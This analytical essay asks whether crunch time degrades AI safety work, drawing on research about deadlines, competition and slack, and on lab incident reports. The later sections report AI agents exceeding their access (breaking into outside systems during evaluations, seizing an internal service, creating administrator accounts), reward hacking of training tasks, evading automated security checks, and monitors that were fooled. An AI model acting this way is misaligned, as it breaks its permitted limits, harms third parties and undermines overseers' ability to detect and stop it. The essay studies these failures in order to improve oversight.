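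*Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity* (Yu and Wang, 2022), a later study, helps explain why pressure hurts some people and not others. It followed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors, with the supervisors rating the employees' creativity. Time pressure was associated with lower creativity where it led to burnout, and with higher creativity where it led employees to reshape their own jobs. Researchers doing open-ended work can often reshape their jobs by dropping a side project or trying a quicker method, but an evaluator with a fixed list of tests and a fixed deadline has much less room to do so.

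### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulators, like safety teams, have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they do so to a timetable. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs. No law forced the agency to meet its deadlines, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

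Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and two colleagues asked whether the FDA's deadlines had made drugs less safe. They had approval times for every new kind of drug molecule the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. Relias Media's *News Briefs* reported that they originally found drugs approved just before the deadline to be four to five times as likely to need a serious safety warning or leave the market.

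That figure is out of date. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, though he replied that the agency's own records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, by his new numbers, the 88 drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. Carpenter maintained that his conclusion was still correct.

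Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs. The argument about record-keeping matters so much because wrong dates for just two or three of them could change the comparison noticeably.

In the original analysis, drugs that missed the deadline did better than drugs approved just in time. This counts against the objection that difficult drugs take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline. If that were the whole explanation, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done worst, since reviewers needed even longer for them. Perhaps reviewers missed a deadline only when they had spotted a problem and wanted to settle it, in which case they used the extra time well. But the comparison comes from the version of the analysis that contained errors, so it deserves less confidence.

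These figures on safety problems also leave out the harm caused by delay. Getting a drug sooner helps the patients who need it, so a regulator that never hurried would harm them.

Carpenter and his colleagues thought the FDA could keep its speed by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times). The Boston hospital trial also supports adding staff, because the interns there made fewer errors when a fourth person joined the usual three. Adding staff is easier for a regulator than for an AI company with three weeks left, since a new member of a safety team will not be much help in the first week.

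### Races to solve a protein

AI companies also hurry because they have rivals. So do scientists, because those who publish a discovery first get most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, to study how this affects the quality of research. Every structure in the archive has objective quality scores. One of them, resolution, measures how fine a detail the experiment could pick out, and it doesn't depend on how persuasively scientists describe their work.

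Hill and Stein begin with a scientist deciding when to publish. Another month would improve the structure, but a rival might publish first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the month would make her paper worth 5% more, and that losing the race would reduce its value by a fifth. She should take the month unless a rival has more than about a 24% chance of finishing in that time. If losing would make the paper worthless to her, she should publish now if that chance exceeds about 5%. A scientist who doesn't care about being first would always take the month.

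Important problems attract more rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will do their most careless work on the proteins that matter most. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of expected citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical promising structure is worse than roughly three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

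Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why structures of important proteins were worse. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. As a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structures from structural genomics consortia, government-funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Their quality dropped less on the important proteins, whereas it should have dropped just as steeply if difficulty were the explanation. The consortia may have differed from university laboratories in other ways, such as equipment or how they chose their targets, so this comparison isn't as good as assigning rivals at random.

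Hill and Stein surveyed scientists from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project they were asked to imagine. Those who imagined a very competitive project said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. This shows only what people expect to do, but the answer is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

Other teams later solved the same proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A developer that releases a dangerous model can't always count on another team to repair the harm.

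*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that teams that finished first got more attention, but that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish theirs. The scientists evidently cut corners for a fairly modest advantage. People who think the winner of an AI race will shape the future have a stronger motive to do the same.

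### Small teams

Advocates of intensity usually want small teams as well as long hours. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) supports the preference for small teams. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and found that small teams tended to open new directions while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. The Conversation reports that the difference appears even between one person and ten, a range that includes many safety teams. John Walsh, a researcher commenting there, thought that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

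The result depends on how Wu and colleagues measure disruption. For each paper, they count the later works that cite it but none of its sources (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only the sources (k). The score is (i − j) / (i + j + k). If ten later works split into six, two and two, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the later works counted cite the paper without citing any of its sources.

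This score measures citing habits, and it can mislead. A paper that lists no sources gets a perfect score the first time anyone cites it. If small teams list fewer sources than large ones, some of their apparent advantage may come from that. The score also doesn't measure whether a paper is right. A false claim that a training method makes models honest would look highly disruptive if it led researchers to abandon sounder work.

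Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't support putting one elite team on the problem. James Evans, one of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that most such attempts will fail, and recommended funding many small, largely separate efforts. That resembles the Manhattan Project's back-up designs more than its 72-hour weeks. The analysis didn't cover how many hours the small teams worked.

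### Spare time and money

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, used data from 264 departments of two multinational companies to argue that innovation is greatest at intermediate levels of slack. With too little, people lack the time or resources to experiment, and with too much, managers stop asking hard questions about projects, so bad ones survive.

Nohria and Gulati relied on surveys from two companies, which may not represent others. In *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014) instead used the accounts of American listed companies from 1993 to 2011. They found a similar relationship between spare money and research spending, even during downturns. But research spending may produce little innovation.

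Both sides can accept that slack helps up to a point and then hurts, because their disagreement is about how much slack safety teams have now. A team that can't finish its essential tests in normal hours has too little, so more would probably help. A research group with years of funding and nothing due is more likely to have too much, which is the problem Holden Karnofsky had in mind when he defended deadlines. Neither study measured how well people catch errors, though, and slack could help with that even at levels where it no longer produces new ideas.

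### Separating hours, deadlines and rivalry

Before a launch, an AI safety team may face long hours, a fixed deadline and a rival all at once. None of these researchers measured all three together, and in each study other things changed along with the one being measured.

| Setting | What the researchers compared | What may also have differed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell factories | Weekly hours | Days off, supplies, demand for shells | Amount made |
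| Project teams | Time pressure that people felt | Hours, interruptions, stage of the project | Signs of creative thinking |
| Drug reviews | Closeness to a deadline | Difficulty of the drug | Later safety problems |
| Protein structures | Likely competition | Difficulty of the protein | Quality of the structure |

The diary study doesn't separate the effect of hours from the effect of deadlines. On high-pressure days people worked longer and switched between more tasks, so some of the 45% drop may come from tiredness or interruptions rather than from the pressure itself. The protein study has a similar problem, because scientists in competitive fields finished two months sooner but could have done so by working weekends, skipping checks, or both. The survey answers suggest that they skipped checks.

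The drug reviews come closest to isolating the effect of a deadline, because the FDA has no competitor trying to approve the same drug first. If Carpenter is right, a deadline alone can make decisions worse. The protein races had no official deadline. Scientists chose when to stop and publish, and fear of a rival was enough to make them stop early. Shorter hours would have solved neither problem, because well-rested people can still rush a paper to beat a rival or approve a drug to meet a deadline.

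Rivalry also seems to both help and harm work. Amabile counted a competitor's upcoming launch among the reasons that could make a deadline feel legitimate and help people think well under pressure. Hill and Stein found that competition led to hasty work and fewer checks. Both could be right, since Amabile was looking for ideas and Hill and Stein were measuring care. An evaluator racing a rival's launch might think of a clever new test for deception, then skip the control run needed to show whether it works.

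## What is known from inside AI developers

Nobody seems to have published data for an AI company like the shell factories' wage records. Outsiders learn about working conditions at AI companies from journalists who interview staff, and about mistakes from the companies' own explanations of what went wrong. Testing whether exhaustion causes the mistakes would require both kinds of information about the same people, which no company appears to have released.

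### Reported hours

In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that people at America's big AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. According to PYMNTS, the report drew on accounts from executives and researchers at firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Many said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, and several who had become multimillionaires said they had no time to enjoy the money.

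The article opened with Josh Batson, the Anthropic researcher who spoke of speedrunning 20 years of science. Batson no longer had time for social media but got a similar thrill from reading colleagues' theories on the company's internal chat. Nathan Lambert, who trains the Olmo family of language models, quotes that opening in *Burning out*, an Interconnects essay about his own overwork.

The BBC followed in August 2026 with interviews of current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described sprints of more than 90 hours a week that could last for weeks. TechSpot reported that a former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. That person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except during sprints. They remembered regular "crisis meetings" and going in at weekends "just to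 catch up or make sure things aren't broken". OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

Both reports are based on interviews with people who agreed to talk, not on surveys, and an engineer who contentedly works 45 hours a week is unlikely to feature in an article about overwork. The hours are also people's own estimates. The interviews show that some staff work 90-hour weeks during a sprint, but not what proportion do. Finding that out would require asking a random sample of employees how many hours they worked last week. The interviews also cover AI staff in general, and safety teams may keep different hours.

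The *Journal*'s interviewees said repeatedly that they had chosen their hours. But workers at Meta told the BBC that the company moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which they called being "drafted", and one former employee said that the only way to refuse was to quit. In Lambert's explanation, researchers choose their hours, but under pressure from the hours others choose. He thinks the best researchers work so much because they feel they will fall behind otherwise, and because there is always one more experiment to run or paper to read.

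Lambert also says that the more burnt out he gets, the worse he writes and the worse he becomes at spotting technical dead ends. Supporters of slack would predict this, and it concerns research, where the laboratory evidence is thinnest. But it is one man's impression of himself, and the emergency doctors' sense of their own tiredness didn't match their test results. Lambert isn't against hard work. He rowed for a university crew that won three championships in four years, and says that training for 20 hours a week on top of his studies can feel easy to someone who loves it. He thinks AI researchers should copy the way athletes rest, because mental sharpness can fade sooner than physical fitness.

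AI tools may add to people's workload. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed hundreds of workers at an American technology company for eight months and found that those using AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day, according to TechSpot. They also had to spend time checking what the tools produced. The workers weren't safety staff, but checking what AI produces is a large part of a safety team's job.

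### Stress without a product to sell

In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on sick leave and low morale at the UK AI Security Institute, relying on unnamed sources. According to Kommersant, the newspaper also found researchers leaving the field because of exhaustion, psychological strain or doubts about whether their own work was safe.

On its recruitment page, the UK AI Security Institute promises much of what supporters of slack want, including freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", hybrid working and at least 25 days of annual leave. Staff may not take what they are entitled to. But the stress is less surprising if the pressure comes from outside. The institute has no product to launch, but it tests unreleased models for companies that set their own release dates, so moving safety staff out of a company doesn't free them from its deadlines.

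The number of people on sick leave, given only as "several", is hard to interpret without knowing how many others stayed well or how many would be on leave in an ordinary office. But even a few absences can matter in a small team. Kommersant argues that when experienced testers leave or fall ill, there is less independent testing just when new models need it. If two people in a team of ten go on leave and the list of tests stays the same, the other eight have a quarter more work. That turns a 40-hour week into a 50-hour one, which may make someone else ill.

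### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had days with a model where they used to have weeks, and that they could do little in that time. Axios reported that companies often give testers a single connection to the model, shared with other testers, and that they soon reach its limit on requests.

Longer hours don't help much with that problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cap lets a team collect 1,000 test conversations a day. A computer can send the requests overnight, so the team can collect 5,000 in five days however many hours the staff work. In three weeks it could collect 21,000. The team could use its evenings to read the conversations more closely, but it would need a longer window or a higher cap to collect more of them.

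Outside testers are in a poor position to ask for more time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies let outsiders test their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this was why testers got short windows and limited access. An evaluator who insists on another week may worry about being left out next time. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated, which makes results harder to interpret.

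Money is also short. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, an expense that working longer hours would not cover.

In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that an unnamed OpenAI representative had acknowledged that the safety review for the launch of GPT-4o was compressed into a single week, according to an article on TechYes. The representative said this was "just not the best way to do it" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety.

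Both statements could be true if staff ran every planned test in that week, either by working very long hours or because the list was short. But the admission deserves more weight than the denial, because it went against the company's interest. GPT-4's testers had about six months. But a later model that resembles an earlier one may need less testing, and the article doesn't identify any danger that the GPT-4o review missed. The GPT-4o case is evidence of a rushed process, as with the drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, but it lacks the later safety record that made the drug study informative.

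### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic has described in more detail how its checks fell behind. The company noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had learned to exploit flaws in its tasks. Starting with that model, it built tools to watch for unwanted behavior during training. At first these were a handful of automatic detectors, and it later added an automated review of every training environment, before and during each run. If the review flagged an environment, a person had to decide whether the problem was real.

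By the spring of 2026 faulty environments were arriving more quickly than people could filter or fix them, Anthropic wrote that August.

Longer hours can close a gap like this only if it is small. Suppose a system flags 100 environments a week and the reviewers together can judge two an hour. In a 40-hour week they get through 80, so the backlog grows by 20. They need to work 50 hours to keep up. If the company doubles its output of environments, they need 100 hours a week, the top of the range in the *Journal*'s report. If it doubles again, they need 200 hours, which is more than the 168 in a week.

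Anthropic had also found that it was accidentally training some models on their chain of thought. While tracing the problem to several wrong settings, engineers discovered other faults caused by messy code that had built up over time. Code often gets messy when nobody has time to tidy it, but the company didn't give that as the reason.

When the company froze changes to the environments that April, one group of staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the company asked the people who had made the environments to test and repair them. Every environment and reward now had to meet an agreed specification, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before anyone could train a model on it again.

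The faults that staff found in over 10% of the environments ranged from exploitable scoring to tasks that didn't work, so many of them may have been harmless. Still, these environments were already part of Anthropic's training, and staff found the faults when the company stopped adding new environments, which supports the case for slack. Anthropic hasn't reported how much progress it lost during the month.

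The reviewers who dismissed valid warnings as false positives may have grown used to false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. Two-thirds of its 270 warnings are then false. Even a well-rested reviewer who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next warning. If engineers improve the detector so that it still catches 90 faulty environments but wrongly flags only 45 sound ones, reviewers have half as many warnings to read, and two-thirds of them are real. Anthropic hasn't published its error rates, but it plans to make its detectors more precise and is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

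Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the break-ins by its models that it disclosed that summer, and that its quality control may have prevented something worse, but it hasn't confirmed either. In a later assessment, it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that had let one of the models carry on. It found examples of such reasoning in training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on.

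In its August account, Anthropic describes too much work for the people and tools available, but doesn't mention its reviewers' hours or fatigue. Excessive workload seems to have raised errors in the ROSTERS trial, even though the doctors slept more. Anthropic's reviewers may also have been exhausted, but nothing the company has published shows it.

### What the security push missed

That same April, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to harden its defences that took priority over all other work, including research where necessary. Besides the 150 or so product engineers who changed jobs, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. They cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure.

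Advocates of intensity would recognise the single goal and the urgency. But Anthropic made room for the work by dropping other work, which is closer to what supporters of slack recommend. The effort is in many ways a good example of how to run a surge.

Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. All four break-ins happened in evaluations that one outside partner had built. The first was in January, before the push began.

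People working hard toward strict criteria will fix what the criteria cover. The exit criteria defined when each team's job was done, and nobody seems to have asked what they left out. That's easy to say with hindsight, and a slower effort might have left out evaluations too. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own.

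Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, drew attention to those dates in a letter to the company. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the AI security company Irregular, had noticed unusual activity in the evaluation environments before then. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs, and complained that an earlier reply had not answered that question. Workload would be a much better explanation if somebody had that job but was too busy to do it than if Anthropic had a gap in its organisation and nobody had the job.

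### A report written in a week

Anthropic published its first account of the break-ins on 30 July, a week after it started looking. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of evaluations in which a model might have reached the internet. It reported three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation.

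Anthropic had to make two corrections in September. First, the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. Anthropic said it had chosen the search method because of the number of records and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Second, it withdrew part of its explanation. After closer study, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model said it believed, and that wanting to publish promptly had limited the first analysis.

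This is the clearest public case of a developer itself attributing errors in safety work to speed. It fits Schmied's worry about pushing toward a goal, since the first explanation was also the more comfortable one for the company. But Anthropic had good reason to hurry, because other organisations needed to know that a model had broken into their systems, and waiting until September for a perfect report would have left them uninformed for six more weeks. Anthropic could have published the facts in July and discussed the models' beliefs later.

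The correction also depended on more time and an outside investigator. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They then ran a much wider search of about 481 million records and had an AI model examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

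### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The dates and decisions below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | One team observed it, but its significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
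| Saturday 27 June | A security alert about suspicious activity in the research network | Traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board, and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, then signs that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| Tuesday 7 July | No new alert reported | Restarted cybersecurity evaluations |
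| Friday 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in, from the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check on OpenAI's own data |
| Sunday 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigated, stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first signs appeared more than six weeks before the breach, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI itself wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

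The responders on 27 June investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, but they misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning. The evaluation asked models to find and exploit security flaws, so the responders may have taken an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working. If so, they faced the same difficulty as Anthropic's reviewers, who had to pick out the real warnings from a stream of false ones. It would help to know how many other alerts the on-call staff rightly let pass that month, because one bad call in five hundred would suggest much better judgment than one in five.

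Information also failed to reach leaders. A team had seen agents using the message board in late May, and the June responders found it again. Yet OpenAI admits that by early July the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know the board existed or understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the damaged service, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had seized control. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "At the time, the broader containment and alignment implications [...] were not yet understood".

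This case should not be counted as evidence about long hours. OpenAI's description of the June decision doesn't mention how many people were on call, how long they had been working or what else they had to deal with. Any of these might have contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell. The timing of the security alerts doesn't show that tired staff were to blame. All three came at a weekend, one of them the Independence Day weekend, but people did stop the evaluations after the 19 July alert, which arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in California.

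OpenAI's own explanation is organisational. It concluded that this kind of behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. It had monitored models' written reasoning mainly where staff used models for coding, and much less in research. The company is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert. It says it is still reviewing the "operating practices" that shaped its response, and workload could still come up in that review.

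Some of the trouble began with the tasks, before responders had anything to see. In the evaluation that led to the breach, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. During the breach, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. One of the earliest warning signs, on 8 May, also involved a task that was accidentally impossible because it depended on documents the agent couldn't open. Anthropic also found that environments a model can't solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. Checking whether each task has an honest solution may do more good than having better-rested responders, but people tend to skip such checks when they have too many tasks to build.

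People might still have caught the agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, independent investigations by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people. This is an argument for giving someone the time to look for such behavior and the authority to stop it.

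Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly mobilised teams across the company. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training of the main model involved. Both sides can support this kind of surge, since the emergency was real and people knew what to do about it.

### What outside reviewers can see

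METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents could fill some of these gaps. The agreement lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR, so investigators could ask them how much work the reviewers had and how it was organised. The first term was eight weeks, but Anthropic said METR could have as much time as it thought necessary. Few of the testers who spoke to Axios had a similar offer before a release. The investigation doesn't appear to have produced public findings by early November 2026.

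That autumn, METR published two other reviews of Anthropic, which are easy to confuse with this one. The first is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who relied entirely on the company's internal risk report from August. They called their work relatively lightweight and didn't have the wider access that Anthropic later promised to independent evaluators.

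The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November after an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders who ask about safety staff may face the same obstacle, since details of who reviews what, and how quickly, could also reveal how a company trains its models.

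METR estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a safety team tests models at the same intervals and has the same time for each round, it now has to cover nearly twice as much change per round.

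Evaluators can use AI too. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people may well misjudge their own productivity. It also covers many kinds of work, and AI may speed up judging warnings less than writing code. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on records of its break-ins and found that it would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

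## Whether safety teams should be exempt from crunch

In the last weeks before a launch, a manager could tell the safety team to keep normal hours while everyone else works weekends. That would exempt the team from crunch only in a narrow sense, because it would still have to run the same tests by the same date. The company could instead guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time with the model, forbid rushed release decisions, or limit engineers' output to what reviewers can check. These protections help different kinds of safety work, and a company in a hurry could get around any of them.

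### A cap on hours

A cap on working hours is most useful in jobs where lapses of attention cause the most damage, such as reading transcripts or judging alerts. Researchers gain less from a cap because their worst mistakes tend to come from pursuing a wrong idea for months.

In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised American nuclear plants that nobody should work more than 16 hours straight or 72 hours in a week, according to its *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*. In 1999 Barry Quigley, who worked at a plant in Illinois, petitioned for limits of 60 hours a week and 108 hours a fortnight, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The NRC adopted binding limits in 2008 but kept the weekly maximum at 72 hours.

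The current version, *§ 26.205 Work hours* in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits anyone with listed duties to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Workers must normally have ten hours off between shifts, and 34 hours off in a row at least once every nine days. The plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

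So a plant can ask for an occasional 72-hour week, the length of a 996 week, but not for many in a row. An average of 54 hours allows 324 hours over six weeks. Two 72-hour weeks use 144 of those, leaving an average of 45 hours for the other four weeks. The 60 hours that Sergey Brin recommended would exceed the average if worked every week, and the 90-hour sprints that some AI staff describe would break the weekly limit.

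The NRC's limits apply only to people whose duties "directly affect safety and security". An AI developer could draw up a similar list of duties that includes judging alerts and reading release transcripts but leaves out most research. Once a nuclear worker takes on a listed duty, the plant must count all the hours that person works there during the period, including hours spent on other tasks. Under the same rule, a researcher who had already spent 70 hours that week on an experiment couldn't spend Saturday checking a model for release.

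Under *§ 437.51* of the Code of Federal Regulations, people responsible for safety during rocket flights under an experimental permit may work at most 12 hours at a stretch and 60 hours in the seven days before a flight. An AI developer could easily copy this by limiting evaluators' hours in the week before a release decision.

The easiest way to get around a cap on working hours is to work unrecorded hours. This is easier for an evaluator, who can read transcripts on a laptop at home, than for a reactor operator, who has to be in the control room. The NRC lets plants leave shift handovers out of the hours they count, along with unscheduled help by telephone from home if it takes no more than about 30 minutes in a break between shifts. A similar exception at an AI company could exempt much of the work the cap is meant to limit, because so much of that work happens on screens and in chat messages.

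A company could also obey the cap without reducing the workload. Its staff would then have to rush, as the rested doctors in the ROSTERS trial apparently did. The NRC partly addresses this by requiring plants to check each year whether they have enough staff, based on the hours people worked and the exceptions they received.

Regulators can loosen even legal limits on work hours to help meet a schedule. When a nuclear plant shuts down a reactor, for example to refuel it, the rules on days off are looser for 60 days. In January 2026 the NRC let some workers at the Palisades plant follow those looser rules for up to 60 days even though the ordinary rules would have applied, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. The NRC granted Palisades another exemption that March, which PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) describes as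 helping to avoid delays.

During the Covid-19 pandemic the NRC allowed six plants to schedule 12-hour days for two weeks, or 84 hours a week, according to *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*. The NRC said plants that wanted such exemptions had to manage fatigue in other ways. In June 2026 it proposed a standing exception of up to 60 days for events that force staff to remain on site, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Plants still need people to run them during a pandemic, so some of these exceptions are reasonable. The rules also don't show how many accidents the limits have prevented, if any.

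### A guaranteed test window

A guaranteed window gives evaluators, including outside testers, a minimum time with a model before anyone decides whether to release it.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting a minimum time for safety testing. Companies that sign the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, agree to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. For most risks and methods, the chapter suggests "at least 20 business days". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice that may shape what people expect of developers elsewhere.

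Twenty business days, or four working weeks, is as long as the imagined evaluation team would need to test for all 20 hazards while working normal hours. The code also requires adequate access to the model, computing power and staff. Without those, evaluators could spend a longer window waiting for a shared connection.

But the code gives the 20 days only as an example, and a company could argue that its tests need less. It could also start counting the days when evaluators receive an early version of the model, then keep changing the model while they work, so that they spend four weeks testing a version the public never uses. The code also asks for adequate staffing, but a company that hires outside evaluators may rely on their own assurance that they have enough people, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to give that assurance.

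Companies can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant danger, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. The company must also not foresee the model causing harm in a materially different way. That makes sense for a minor update, but the company judges this itself, and the benchmarks can be lightweight. The earlier model must normally have had the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, which makes it harder to approve a long line of models by comparing each with the one before.

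Regulators of Covid-19 vaccines had a better basis for choosing a length of time. Developers saved time by building factories early, but the FDA refused to shorten the follow-up of trial participants any further. In October 2020 it asked for data following at least half the participants for at least two months after their final dose before it would consider emergency authorisation.

Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give doctors time to see and evaluate them. That period would also give an early sign of whether protection was fading, though it was too short to show how long protection would last. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses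 a vaccine, so two months was already a compromise made because of the emergency. Krause and Gruber acknowledged an argument for waiting longer, which was that some of the vaccines used technologies no licensed vaccine had used before.

The FDA kept the two-month wait despite political pressure. It published the guidance amid reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The wait made authorisation before the November election unlikely, as CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported. President Trump called the non-binding guidance a "political hit job" on Twitter, according to Roll Call. Krause and Gruber replied in effect that a shorter wait could "destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorisation. The agency's outside advisers broadly agreed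 that the evidence should not fall below this standard, and some had concerns about the two-month median itself, according to FDA slides.

Advocates of intensity can accept this example, since the rest of the programme moved as fast as money allowed. Nobody could shorten those two months by working weekends, because a reaction that takes six weeks to appear won't appear sooner if doctors work longer hours. Waiting still carried a risk, because people could catch Covid-19 in the meantime, and the officials weighed that risk when they settled for two months instead of six.

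AI evaluators have no equivalent of the six weeks, because they don't know how long it usually takes to find a dangerous ability. GPT-4's testers found concerning capabilities only after two months, twice as long as the European code suggests. That is only one case, and testers have learned a lot since. A developer could get a better estimate by recording when evaluators found each serious problem, including those they found after release, and how many hours of testing it took.

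### Sign-off without haste

Even if evaluators have plenty of time with a model, their work can be wasted if senior staff read the report an hour before deciding. A rule against hasty sign-off protects that decision, which people outside the safety team usually make. If Daniel Carpenter is right that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, the rule is worth having even when the reviewers are well rested.

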